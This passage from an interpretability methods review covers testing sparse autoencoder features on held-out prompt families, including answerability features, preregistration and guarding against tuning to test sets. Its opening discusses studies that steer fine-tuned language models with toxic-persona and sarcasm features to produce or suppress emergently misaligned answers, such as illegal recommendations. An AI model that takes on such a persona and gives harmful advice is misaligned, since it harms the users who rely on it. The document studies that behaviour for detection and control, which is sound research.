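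The suppression results therefore come from the same kinds of model the features came from, and the new kinds of data were used only to test feature activation. The same 44 prompts were also used to rank the features, choose the ten and measure the effect of steering.

Wang and colleagues report two other findings that reduce this concern. First, a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features consistently, so a search on the health model alone would have found much the same features. Suppressing them in the other eight models would then have been close to a held-out test. Second, when features were ranked on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. The selection of these features therefore doesn't depend on the evaluation prompts, although their estimated effects may still be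 somewhat high.

On a broader set of prompts, steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering it with a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Researchers who claim that either feature "controls misalignment" would therefore need to specify which kind.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and on good advice from the same domain. Comparing the two removes features that respond only to the subject. They chose 126 of the features whose activation differed most, based on descriptions of what activates them. Of these, 25 produced misaligned answers under steering. The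 strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

For each feature, they chose the strength that gave the highest rate of misaligned answers with no more than 10% incoherent. They made that choice using the same outcome they reported, so the 62% is probably somewhat too high. But chance can't explain the overall result. They also steered 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of features with large shifts, and took the best rate for each. In Gemma 2 9B, the random features averaged 0.06%, compared with 4.63% for the chosen ones, and the gaps in Llama and Qwen were similar. The most promising features got extra trials at intermediate strengths, but a few more trials are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

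Steering towards features and steering away from them identified different features as important. When Vetter and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models away from one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, misaligned answers fell to about 1% in all three domains. But steering away from the features that most strongly produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not suppress it across domains. A model can respond strongly to steering with a feature without depending on that feature for the behaviour that fine-tuning produced.

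The feature search used all three domains and gave priority to features that ranked highly in several, so no domain was held out. Suppression worked most consistently in the medical models and least well in the security models. A demanding test of whether the effect extends to a new domain would be to choose features and suppression strengths using only medical and legal data, then test them on the security models.

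## Whether features keep their meaning on new families

Before intervening on a new family, researchers can check whether a feature still detects its concept there by comparing its activation on items that contain the concept with its activation on matched items that don't.

### Answerability features on other datasets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran this check on nearly the same concept as the invented study. They searched the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 for features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. Their discovery condition was 2,000 SQuAD items, each pairing a question with a short passage that may or may not contain the answer. They fitted a cut-off to each feature's activation on the final token, then applied the best features, with the same cut-offs,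 to new SQuAD items and four other datasets. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the whole activation vector.

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Accuracy at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, new items | The passage lacks the answer | Best features about 0.8, linear probe about 0.9 |
| IDK | A very short passage lacks the answer | A few features match the probe |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with another item's passage | Features do badly |
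| Equations | One variable has no value | Several features and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of a person with a made-up name | A few features do fairly well, the probe badly |

Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to the features or the probe. Both kept their accuracy on new items and new wording, but not on every new family. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Uneven transfer of activation is therefore not unique to SAEs.

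When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found at least one feature for each with over 80% accuracy on that dataset. This doesn't guarantee that any single feature works on all of them. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those selected using SQuAD. If a shortlist fails on a new family, the SAE may still contain a suitable feature that ranked too low on the discovery condition to be included.

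Discovering features on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made most results worse, perhaps because all of BoolQ's unanswerable items were made by pairing a question with the wrong passage.

These accuracies may not predict whether ablating a feature has an effect, because the main results use each feature's value before the SAE sets small values to zero. That value can differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the feature is inactive on both. Zero-ablation would then change nothing. Heindrich and colleagues found fewer useful features when they used the final activations, although some still worked across datasets.

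A fixed cut-off can also make a feature look worse than it is. Suppose a feature's activation is about 8 on unanswerable SQuAD items and 2 on answerable ones, so the cut-off is 5. If the values on equations are 4 and 1, the feature's accuracy falls to 50% even though it still separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the AUC, which is the probability that a random unanswerable item has a higher activation than a random answerable one.

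### Probes built from many features

A probe can combine many features, which might make it more reliable than any one of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on Gemma 2 9B, using eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. They translated three datasets into another language and, in three more, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two were harder versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment. On 300 of these changed test prompts per dataset, probes on SAE features often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations.

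One possible reason for the poor results was that the SAE probes relied on features irrelevant to the task. For three tasks with poor results, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight top-ranked features, had one language model describe them and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant feature responded to mentions of living rooms, and the least relevant to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on one of the others, so removing the less relevant features helped only slightly on these two tasks.

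In a later reply, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute SAEs' poor generalization to the directions they learn. They created artificial activations from known concepts, so they could tell which concepts an SAE had recovered. They trained SAEs on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. For example, the training data might combine concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data 1 with 3. The SAEs did poorly on the new combinations. The researchers then replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each input. This didn't close the gap when the procedure used the SAE's directions, but it was nearly perfect with the true directions.

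Results on other artificial data support the same conclusion. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes identified known concepts with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations contained the information, but individual SAE features captured it less accurately.

Better SAEs have not yet solved the problem. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that clearly outperforms earlier ones on one standard benchmark, but only slightly on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Results are more favourable for image models, where *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features classified shifted images better than the original activations did, except in one older type of network.

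### Reasoning features that respond to words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts.

For each feature, a few of the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active were inserted into ordinary text, for example three tokens into a 64-token passage. A feature that tracks reasoning should hardly respond to this, but 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration, became detectably more active.

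That range includes small effects. In the 14 configurations in the main results, 44% of the 1,400 features showed a large increase ($d$ of at least 0.8), 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% a negligible one. The small increases are the least certain, because Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its largest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. The comparison is with the same text before the insertion, so even a large $d$ doesn't mean the feature became as active as it is on real reasoning.

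They then examined 248 of the features with a negligible response. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation and wrote two kinds of counterexample: ordinary text that should activate the feature, and a paraphrase of a reasoning text that should not. The ordinary text counted if it raised the activation above half the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts, and the paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal academic wording.

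Having Gemini search for counterexamples is a much harsher test of a feature than a held-out family. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature could fail even if it tracked reasoning in most natural text. A held-out family measures how well the feature works on prompts that nobody wrote to defeat it. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features with a single meaning. They don't rule out features that respond to both reasoning and its usual wording, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

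Their explanation for the dependence on words starts from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a reasoning text always adds a cue along one direction $\mathbf{v}_1$, while the rest of its content varies from text to text across $k-1$ other directions:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector in those other directions with an average squared length of 1. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, minimising the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activation sets any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the rest by $\lambda/2$.

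With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty shrinks each coordinate toward zero by up to 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the variable content is spread over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is only 0.1, and the SAE keeps about 1% of the squared length. If it is spread over four directions, the SAE keeps about 50%. The penalty therefore removes more of the variable content than of a stable cue of the same total size, especially when that content is spread over many directions.

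This argument assumes that reasoning texts have nothing in common except the cue. If the model also represented all reasoning with a single direction separate from the cue, the penalty would treat that direction the same way as the cue. The theorem explains why an SAE might represent only the cue when a concept has no stable direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning has no such direction. For unanswerable questions, the work on linear directions described earlier suggests that a stable direction exists.

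### Features trained on longer stretches of text

Training an SAE on activations averaged over many tokens may reduce its dependence on particular words, because a single word has little influence on the average of a long chunk. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained an SAE to reconstruct the average activation vectors of chunks of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. They compared this chunk-level SAE with two trained on individual tokens, using the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 65,536 features for each.

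The test covered five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which a person revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. For each kind, Wang, Yang and colleagues used 400 passages to choose one feature from each SAE. They also set a cut-off that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded, and fixed the feature and cut-off before testing on 100 further passages. A language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the words that usually signal it, and the other kept those words but removed the reasoning.

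Without the signal words, the chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. This is evidence that SAE features can capture more than the usual wording of a kind of reasoning.

However, the comparison favours the chunk-level SAE. The rewrites removed the words that most activated the token-level features, while the versions without reasoning kept those words. The procedure did not target the chunk-level features in the same way. A language model wrote all the passages, so they may also share other patterns.

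The results are weaker on a combined score, which averages how often a feature detects reasoning without signal words and how often it correctly ignores passages that have the words but no reasoning. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, both below the 50% that a feature would score by never activating. Three versions of a related chunk-level SAE scored 59 to 64%.

Chunk-level features are also harder to ablate, since they have no activation on individual tokens. Subtracting a feature's contribution from every token's vector lowers the chunk average by the right amount, but it also changes the vectors of tokens that may be unrelated to the feature.

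### Reading a failure

If a candidate feature found on invented people fails on the equations, there are at least six possible causes, each with a check that would support it.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't show the behaviour | Measure how often the unedited model declines | It rarely declines unanswerable equations |
| The feature responds to a cue | Add an invented name to answerable equations | The feature becomes active |
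| The SAE splits the concept over several features | Repeat the search in a smaller SAE at the same layer | One feature there covers people and equations |
| A narrower feature has absorbed part of the candidate | Look for a feature with a similar direction that is active where the candidate is silent | Ablating the narrower feature makes the model decline less |
| The dictionary is weak | Train a linear probe on the discovery items and test it on equations | The probe works, but no SAE feature does |
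| The model uses a different mechanism | Find features on each family and ablate them on the other | Each set affects only its own family, in more than one SAE |

The first check takes the least effort, and researchers should already have done it when choosing the families. None of the others is conclusive alone. For example, a linear probe may fail on a new family because it also relied on a cue, so the dictionary may still be at fault. Any new candidate from these checks has to be tested on fresh families, as do the explanations for the reversal on missing attachments.

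Splitting occurs when an SAE has several narrow features for something that a smaller SAE would represent with one. A large SAE might have separate features for unfamiliar people, unknown variables and missing passages. Each would be correct for its own family but inactive on the others, so a search on invented people would find only the first. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a related problem in image models, where features may detect an unseen concept accurately but cover only part of it.

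Absorption stops a broad feature from activating on some inputs it should cover. Ma and colleagues describe the standard example, in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but activating both increases the sparsity penalty. If their directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the total is 2. If the narrow feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent both with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The broad feature then doesn't activate on "short", even though its direction is still present in the model's activations.

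In the same way, a feature for equations with an unknown variable could absorb a general feature for unanswerable questions. Ablating the general feature on the equations would then have no effect, but steering with it could still make the model decline to answer. In the example with two equal parts, the narrow feature's direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general one, so researchers could use this similarity to search for the narrow feature.

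### When the failure belongs to the dictionary

Researchers can repeat the test with another SAE to find out whether a failure depends on the dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for vision models, using three combinations of model, layer and SAE size. For each combination, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in random seed, paired the features with the most similar directions, and ablated the two features of each pair separately on the same held-out images.

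A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the combination. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. Many features therefore have a working counterpart in another SAE, but a researcher can't assume that a given feature does.

Similar directions are not enough, because the two features may be active on different parts of the input. Li measures the difference between their contributions at the edited layer with

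$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. If $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the result is 0.29, which is above Li's limit of 0.25 for predicting that a pair will pass. This formula needs only the activations at one layer, so it is a cheap first check. The pass rates come from image models and may differ in language models.

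SAEs from different sources can differ more systematically than SAEs trained with the same recipe and different seeds. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants in six language models. These features are the easiest to compare because everyone can agree on what they should detect. Ablating one lowered the model's logit for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE.

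How far the damage lasted depended on the SAE family, a collection of SAEs trained with the same recipe. Cho and colleagues report that, on the same base model, features from two families, GemmaScope and BatchTopK, had a lasting effect on the output. With features from a third, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98% of cases. The type of activation function did not explain the difference, so other parts of the training recipe are the likely cause. Cho and colleagues suggest that more complex features are at least as unstable, but they did not test this.

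In the invented study, the researchers could use only the invented people to find the candidate's closest counterpart in a second SAE, ideally from a different family. If the counterpart works on the equations and the original doesn't, the problem is in the first SAE. If both fail, the problem is more likely to be a cue or the model itself, although the two SAEs could share a weakness.

### Different components, one mechanism

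When separate searches on people and equations return different features, the model doesn't necessarily handle the two families differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears in the prompt, A B C appears again later, and the model must predict D. They built four sets of prompts from tokens in different frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth by sampling tokens according to how often they occur. They then searched for the circuit behind the behaviour three times per set in each of five Pythia models.

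The 75 circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with one band also helped on the others. The connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands gave no reliable sign that the computations differed. Even repeated searches on the same band returned different connections. Apparently several circuits can perform the task, and small differences in the prompts determine which one the search returns.

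Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when there were two. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one signal and to answer from memory after another. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

This result applies only indirectly to SAE features. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits made of connections between large components and did not test features inside a component. Their bands also differed in tokens but not in the kind of task, so they were closer to new items than to new families. But the same cross-test works for features. If ablating the features found on equations also reduces refusals about invented people, and vice versa, the two searches have probably found different parts of one mechanism.

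### Testing a set of features

If the concept is split across several features, or the model can compensate for losing one, researchers can test a set of features instead. Ablating the whole set can reveal an effect that ablating any one feature does not, and the features can cover different parts of the concept. Li, for example, also tried to reproduce the effect of ablating one feature using up to eight features from another SAE.

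Heindrich and colleagues tested sets of up to five features and found that larger sets were more accurate on SQuAD, but no more accurate than the best single feature on other datasets. Additional features can add cues from the discovery condition as easily as missing parts of the concept.

A set also supports a weaker claim. Suppose it contains five features, each of which affects a different held-out family. The set passes on all five families, although no single feature's effect transfers across them. The researchers could report that the set contains features the model uses in each family, but not that they have found a general feature for unanswerable questions. To check whether any one feature has an effect across families, they can ablate each member separately and then ablate the set with one member left out at a time.

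There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features from fifty, so picking the best-looking set can inflate its measured effect even more than picking the best-looking single feature. Control sets need the same number of features and the same total edit size as the chosen set.

A weighted set of features effectively becomes a linear probe as it grows, because enough features can add up to almost any direction. Heindrich and colleagues found that the directions of larger sets were closer to those of their linear probes. A large set might predict unanswerable questions well, but readers could no longer check its meaning by looking at what activates a few features. A small set with equal weights is easier to check this way.

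## How a test set gets tuned to, and how to prevent it

A held-out family gives independent evidence only as long as its results don't influence the study. In the invented study, missing attachments reversed the predicted effect and the general claim failed. The researchers would probably look for a reason, and might suspect that the judge prompt led to some replies being misread or that a feature at a neighbouring layer would do better. Either could be true, but if they change the analysis and rerun it on the same five families, a pass is weaker evidence than the pass rule assumes, because results from those families influenced the choice of analysis.

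### How results get back into the study

| What researchers change after seeing the results | Example |
|---|---|
| Settings | Trying other layers, SAE widths, steering strengths or outcome measures until one passes |
| Judge prompt | Deciding that "I'm not sure, but probably 5" no longer counts as declining |
| Families | Dropping missing attachments because the files "were a special case" |
| Concept | Claiming a feature for unanswerable questions "as opposed to impossible requests", which happens to exclude missing attachments |
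| New families | Writing more items while knowing what activates the candidate |

Each of these changes can have a legitimate reason, which makes them hard to resist, but they can also make a false pass much more likely. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, a cue feature passes each family with probability 0.3 and at least four of five with probability 3%. If the researchers drop one failed family and accept three passes out of the remaining four, they have in effect required only three out of five, and the cue feature passes 16% of the time. Rewording the concept to exclude the failed family has the same effect. If they instead replace every failed family with a new one until four have passed, the cue feature is certain to pass eventually, after an average of 4/0.3, or about 13, families.

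New families can favour the candidate feature even if nobody discards any. Researchers who have spent weeks looking at a feature's strongest activations know that it activates strongly on, say, the word "unknown", and may write "If x is unknown, what is y?" without noticing. A language model that writes items from a description of the feature can introduce the same bias.

Overlap in content between the discovery and test sets is a different problem from tuning. If the test set contains paraphrases of discovery items, or the same invented names, those test items are not new, regardless of what the researchers looked at. Researchers can find this overlap by comparing the texts, and remove it before running any experiments. Comparing the texts can't reveal tuning, which can happen even when every test item is new. The only evidence of tuning is the history of the researchers' decisions.

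### How often a false hypothesis passes

Suppose that a feature has no effect on a family, and that one analysis has a 5% chance of passing it anyway. With $m$ independent analyses, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1-(1-0.05)^m .$$

If there is no real effect and each analysis is an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five analyses, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Two reference values for ablation, two rules for which tokens to edit and five judge prompts are enough to make 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 variants.

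Those variants would not be independent, because they use the same model and the same questions. If a quirk of the 100 equations makes the effect look large under one judge prompt, the effect will probably look large under the others too. The average number of false passes per study is still 20 × 0.05 = 1, but they would be concentrated in fewer studies, with several in some. For one-sided tests whose scores are normally distributed and all equally correlated, the chances of at least one false pass are as follows.

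| Correlation between any two of the 20 variants | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the chance is nearly three times the nominal 5%. Researchers who plan all twenty variants in advance can correct for them by testing each at 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. They can't make this correction for variants they think of along the way, because they don't know how many they would have tried if the early ones had failed.

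### How much defensible choices matter

The calculation would matter little in practice if reasonable analysts nearly always got the same answer. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether they do for circuits in GPT-2, using the same giver-and-recipient task as Munigety. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric and the rule for how many connections to keep, and took every option from published code.

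A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these combinations drawn at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with 41% of these combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The second most common, with 28%, placed it in the late layers.

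Agreeing on one choice in advance helped only a little. Agreeing on the metric helped most, lowering the disagreement to 59.4%. Agreeing on the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. A new sample of items therefore offers no protection if the analysts can still choose the metric.

Part of the 73.2% reflects differences in circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. With a slightly more detailed statement, 27.5% of equal-size pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the circuits do carry information. The rule for choosing circuit size also discarded 52% of the combinations. It did so unevenly, so more than half of the remaining combinations used one of the four metrics.

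These rates measure disagreement, not false passes, and they come from a single model and task. Testing one fixed feature also leaves fewer choices open than searching for a whole circuit. But the results make it unlikely that defensible variants generally behave like the near-duplicates in the lower rows of the table above.

### Four safeguards

The simplest protection is a tuning set that can answer the questions researchers would otherwise use the test set to answer. In the invented study, the tuning set contains only prompts about invented people. A judge prompt that works on those may fail on equations, where a model might decline by writing "x = 12 − y", and the researchers would discover the fault during the final test. They could avoid this by moving one family, such as the passages that lack the answer, into the tuning set. That family would no longer count as held out, and the extra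 split would leave fewer prompts for the remaining four, but the test on them would be fairer.

Next, the researchers write a dated protocol. For the invented study, it would specify the SAE and the feature, the tokens to edit and the value to set, the judge model and its exact prompt, the rules for excluding items, the pass rule, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The researchers can also publish a hash of the item files, a short string computed from their contents that changes if anyone alters a single character.

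Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, with abstracts already drafted for either outcome. Mahale recorded later departures from the plan in an append-only log, noting the date of each and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. When one of the seven search methods crashed on all 220 of its runs, Mahale reported the crash and left the method out instead of repairing it.

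A registration date is weaker evidence here than in a clinical trial, where the patients' results don't exist yet. Anyone can download an open model and run the whole test privately before registering it. Readers have more reason for confidence if someone who has never seen the candidate feature writes the held-out families and hands them over only after the researchers have published their protocol.

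The researchers first try the code on tuning items, because most bugs will show up there. Then they run the test once and log it. If the run crashes before anyone has seen an outcome, they can restart it. If they find a bug after seeing the outcome, they should report the results both with and without the correction.

Researchers can check some things on the held-out families without tuning to them. For example, they can measure how often the unedited model declines, as long as they set the minimum rate beforehand, because this gives them no information about the candidate feature. Recording the candidate's activation on the equations, however, is part of the test. If they find that it doesn't activate there and switch to another candidate, they have used the equations to select a feature.

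The last safeguard is to test a revised claim on new families. Suppose the researchers now believe that the feature covers questions but not requests. The five old families suggested this idea, so they now belong to the tuning set. Testing the new claim requires a new family of each kind, perhaps questions about a conversation that never took place and requests to continue a story the user never supplied. The researchers write down their prediction for each family before running either.

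### Restricting the test in code

Three studies from 2026 apply such safeguards in different ways. *What Would Falsify It?* examines whether a model uses whatever caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models, so the cause was known. The experiments then edited the model's internal representation of the named option and measured the change in the explanation's first token.

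The study divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing by hashing each question's identifier and ranking the hashes within each subtask of the benchmark. The hash depends only on the identifier, so nobody could move an awkward question to another set. The code ran the test only on an explicit command, blocked repeats of completed random seeds, and allowed no more runs after the three planned seeds. Whoever wrote the code could change these restrictions, but they do prevent casual extra runs.

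Without the separate test set, someone could have reported a small but statistically clear effect in Llama-3.2-1B. On the selection questions, erasing the representation of the named option had 0.18% of the effect of naming a different option, and the 95% interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the figure was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

Fixing the controls in advance mattered too. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the fitted direction had a larger effect than erasing a random direction of similar geometry, for all three seeds. But *What Would Falsify It?* also required a comparison with a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and erasing that direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. If researchers had been free to choose between the two controls after seeing the results, they could have presented the same data as a success.

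One result met the fixed criterion. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the representation with the one for a different option had a larger effect than both controls. However, the edit was about three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other. *What Would Falsify It?* reports the pass and this imbalance together, without changing the criterion. Llama-3.2-1B was also an additional model, run after the three main models had failed. Four models and two kinds of edit give eight opportunities to pass, so one pass is weaker evidence than it would be if there had been only one test.

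All three sets contain every subtask and the same sentence about an expert, so the design can support a claim about new questions of the same kind. To support a claim about new families, researchers would have to assign each subtask to only one set and test other kinds of cue.

### Replacing a measure that failed

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, faced a harder problem when their preregistered measure failed. They wanted to predict when an SAE represents related words, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", by one shared direction for fruit instead of a separate direction for each. Suppose $k$ such words are active together, each active feature costs a penalty $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each word from the others. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single shared feature costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2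 k$. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

If a family of words has a high threshold, fewer of its words should share a feature. To test this on a real SAE, Zhang and colleagues took 50 families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured the fraction of words in each family that had the same most active feature. They predicted a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between this fraction and the threshold, and counted anything above −0.3 as a falsification, but the correlation was +0.41.

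They concluded that family size had contaminated the measure. They didn't know $k$, the number of words active together, so they had used the family's size $K$ instead. As family size increases from four to ten, the factor $K/(K-1)$ falls from 1.33 to 1.11, and the chance that any given feature wins on a word falls from 1/4 to 1/10. This shared dependence on family size pushes the correlation upwards whether or not the theory is right.

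They then developed a new measure on the discovery families. It compares how well the SAE's directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match the individual words, and the correlation adjusts for family size. They chose one version for layer 6 and another for layer 11, froze the whole procedure, and only then scored families that shared no parent concepts or words with the discovery set.

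| Layer | Correlation, discovery families | Correlation, held-out families | Held-out families scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

None of 500 random regroupings of the words gave a correlation as strong as either held-out result. This is good evidence that the new measure has the predicted relationship in families not used to design it, but it doesn't confirm the original prediction. Zhang and colleagues developed the new measure after the first had failed, knowing which sign the theory needed, and the theory did not specify a different version for each layer. When they applied layer 6's version to layer 11, the result was no longer clearly different from random regroupings ($p = 0.108$). They publish the failed measure with its original criterion and acknowledge that their checks only partly distinguish a bad measure from a bad theory.

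This test also has far more held-out conditions than the invented study, with 75 and 41 held-out families, because WordNet contains thousands of ready-made families. Kinds of unanswerable question are much harder to find.

### Separate words for every stage

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split their material more finely. In many models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. SAEs trained with different random seeds reconstruct that direction with different features, and these features take many of the top places in rankings by ablation effect. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart in another run.

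To find out whether a ranking without such features is more useful, they tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distracting nouns, each singular or plural (10 × 80 × 40). They used the prompts in five stages: calibration, feature selection, validation, test and confirmation. No template or word appeared in more than one stage, so a feature chosen because of a particular noun would get no advantage from that noun in later stages. A separate confirmation stage is useful in any such design because it leaves one unused set if the test results lead to a revision.

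An edit succeeded if copying five features' activations from a sentence with the other subject changed the verb, but copying them from a sentence that differed only in its distractor did not. The success rate depended heavily on the strength of the edit.

| Model | Original ranking, strength 1 | Corrected ranking, strength 1 | Corrected ranking, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% |
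| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 47.4% |

At strength 1 the edit copies the activations exactly, and at strength 2 it doubles the change. The original ranking's success rate stayed at or below about 0.5% even at strength 2, so the conclusion that the corrected ranking is better in these models doesn't depend on the setting, but the success rate itself does. Delisle and Tan use strength 1 for their main results and give the others in an appendix. A team that picked strength 2 after seeing the table could have reported a rate five times as high for GPT-2. In a second version of the experiment, Delisle and Tan chose features by success rate and edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The task was still subject-verb agreement, but the rate for GPT-2 at strength 1 was 34%.

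Separating the templates and words shows that the features don't depend on particular sentences. All five stages test the same grammatical choice, so this is a test on new wording, not on a new family.

### The reusable holdout

Using a test set only once is wasteful, and *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use one repeatedly. Researchers work freely with one data set, here the tuning set, and query the other, the holdout, through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Each query is for the average of some score between 0 and 1, such as the share of items on which ablation lowers the log-odds of declining. Let $q_T$ be this average on the tuning set and $q_H$ the average on the holdout. The researchers set a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

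1. Compute the gap $|q_H - q_T|$.
2. Compare the gap with $T$, after adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is smaller, return $q_T$. The researchers learn only that their tuning result roughly holds.
4. If the gap is larger, return $q_H$ plus fresh noise, and lower $B$ by one.
5. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

Suppose $T$ is 0.04. One judge prompt scores 0.78 on the tuning set and 0.76 on the holdout, so the algorithm will usually return 0.78. Another scores 0.86 and 0.75. That gap is larger than $T$, probably because the researchers tuned the prompt too closely, so the algorithm returns about 0.75 and uses some of the budget. The noise prevents them from learning how individual holdout items behave, which they would need to know to tune to those items. If the items are independent draws from one population, the answers stay close to the true averages with high probability.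 The number of items needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget.

The method works for large collections of items but not for a handful of families. With 500 items, a single item can change an average by at most 1/500, or 0.002. Noise of about 0.01, five times that, hides the item's effect and barely changes the average. If the claim is about new families, the independent units are the families, and one family out of five can change the average by 0.2. Noise five times that size would be about 1.0, the full range of possible answers.

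The guarantee also requires the holdout to be a random sample of the population in question, and five families chosen because they came to mind are not a random sample. In a test of transfer, the tuning and held-out families also differ on purpose. A feature that works on invented people but not on equations produces a large gap every time, so reporting the failures the study is looking for uses up the budget.

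Researchers could still run Thresholdout separately within each family, for example by putting some equations in the tuning set and others in the holdout. That would stop them from tuning to particular equations, but they could still tune to the equation family as a whole. Testing each family only once is safer when there are only a few.

### The case for exploring freely

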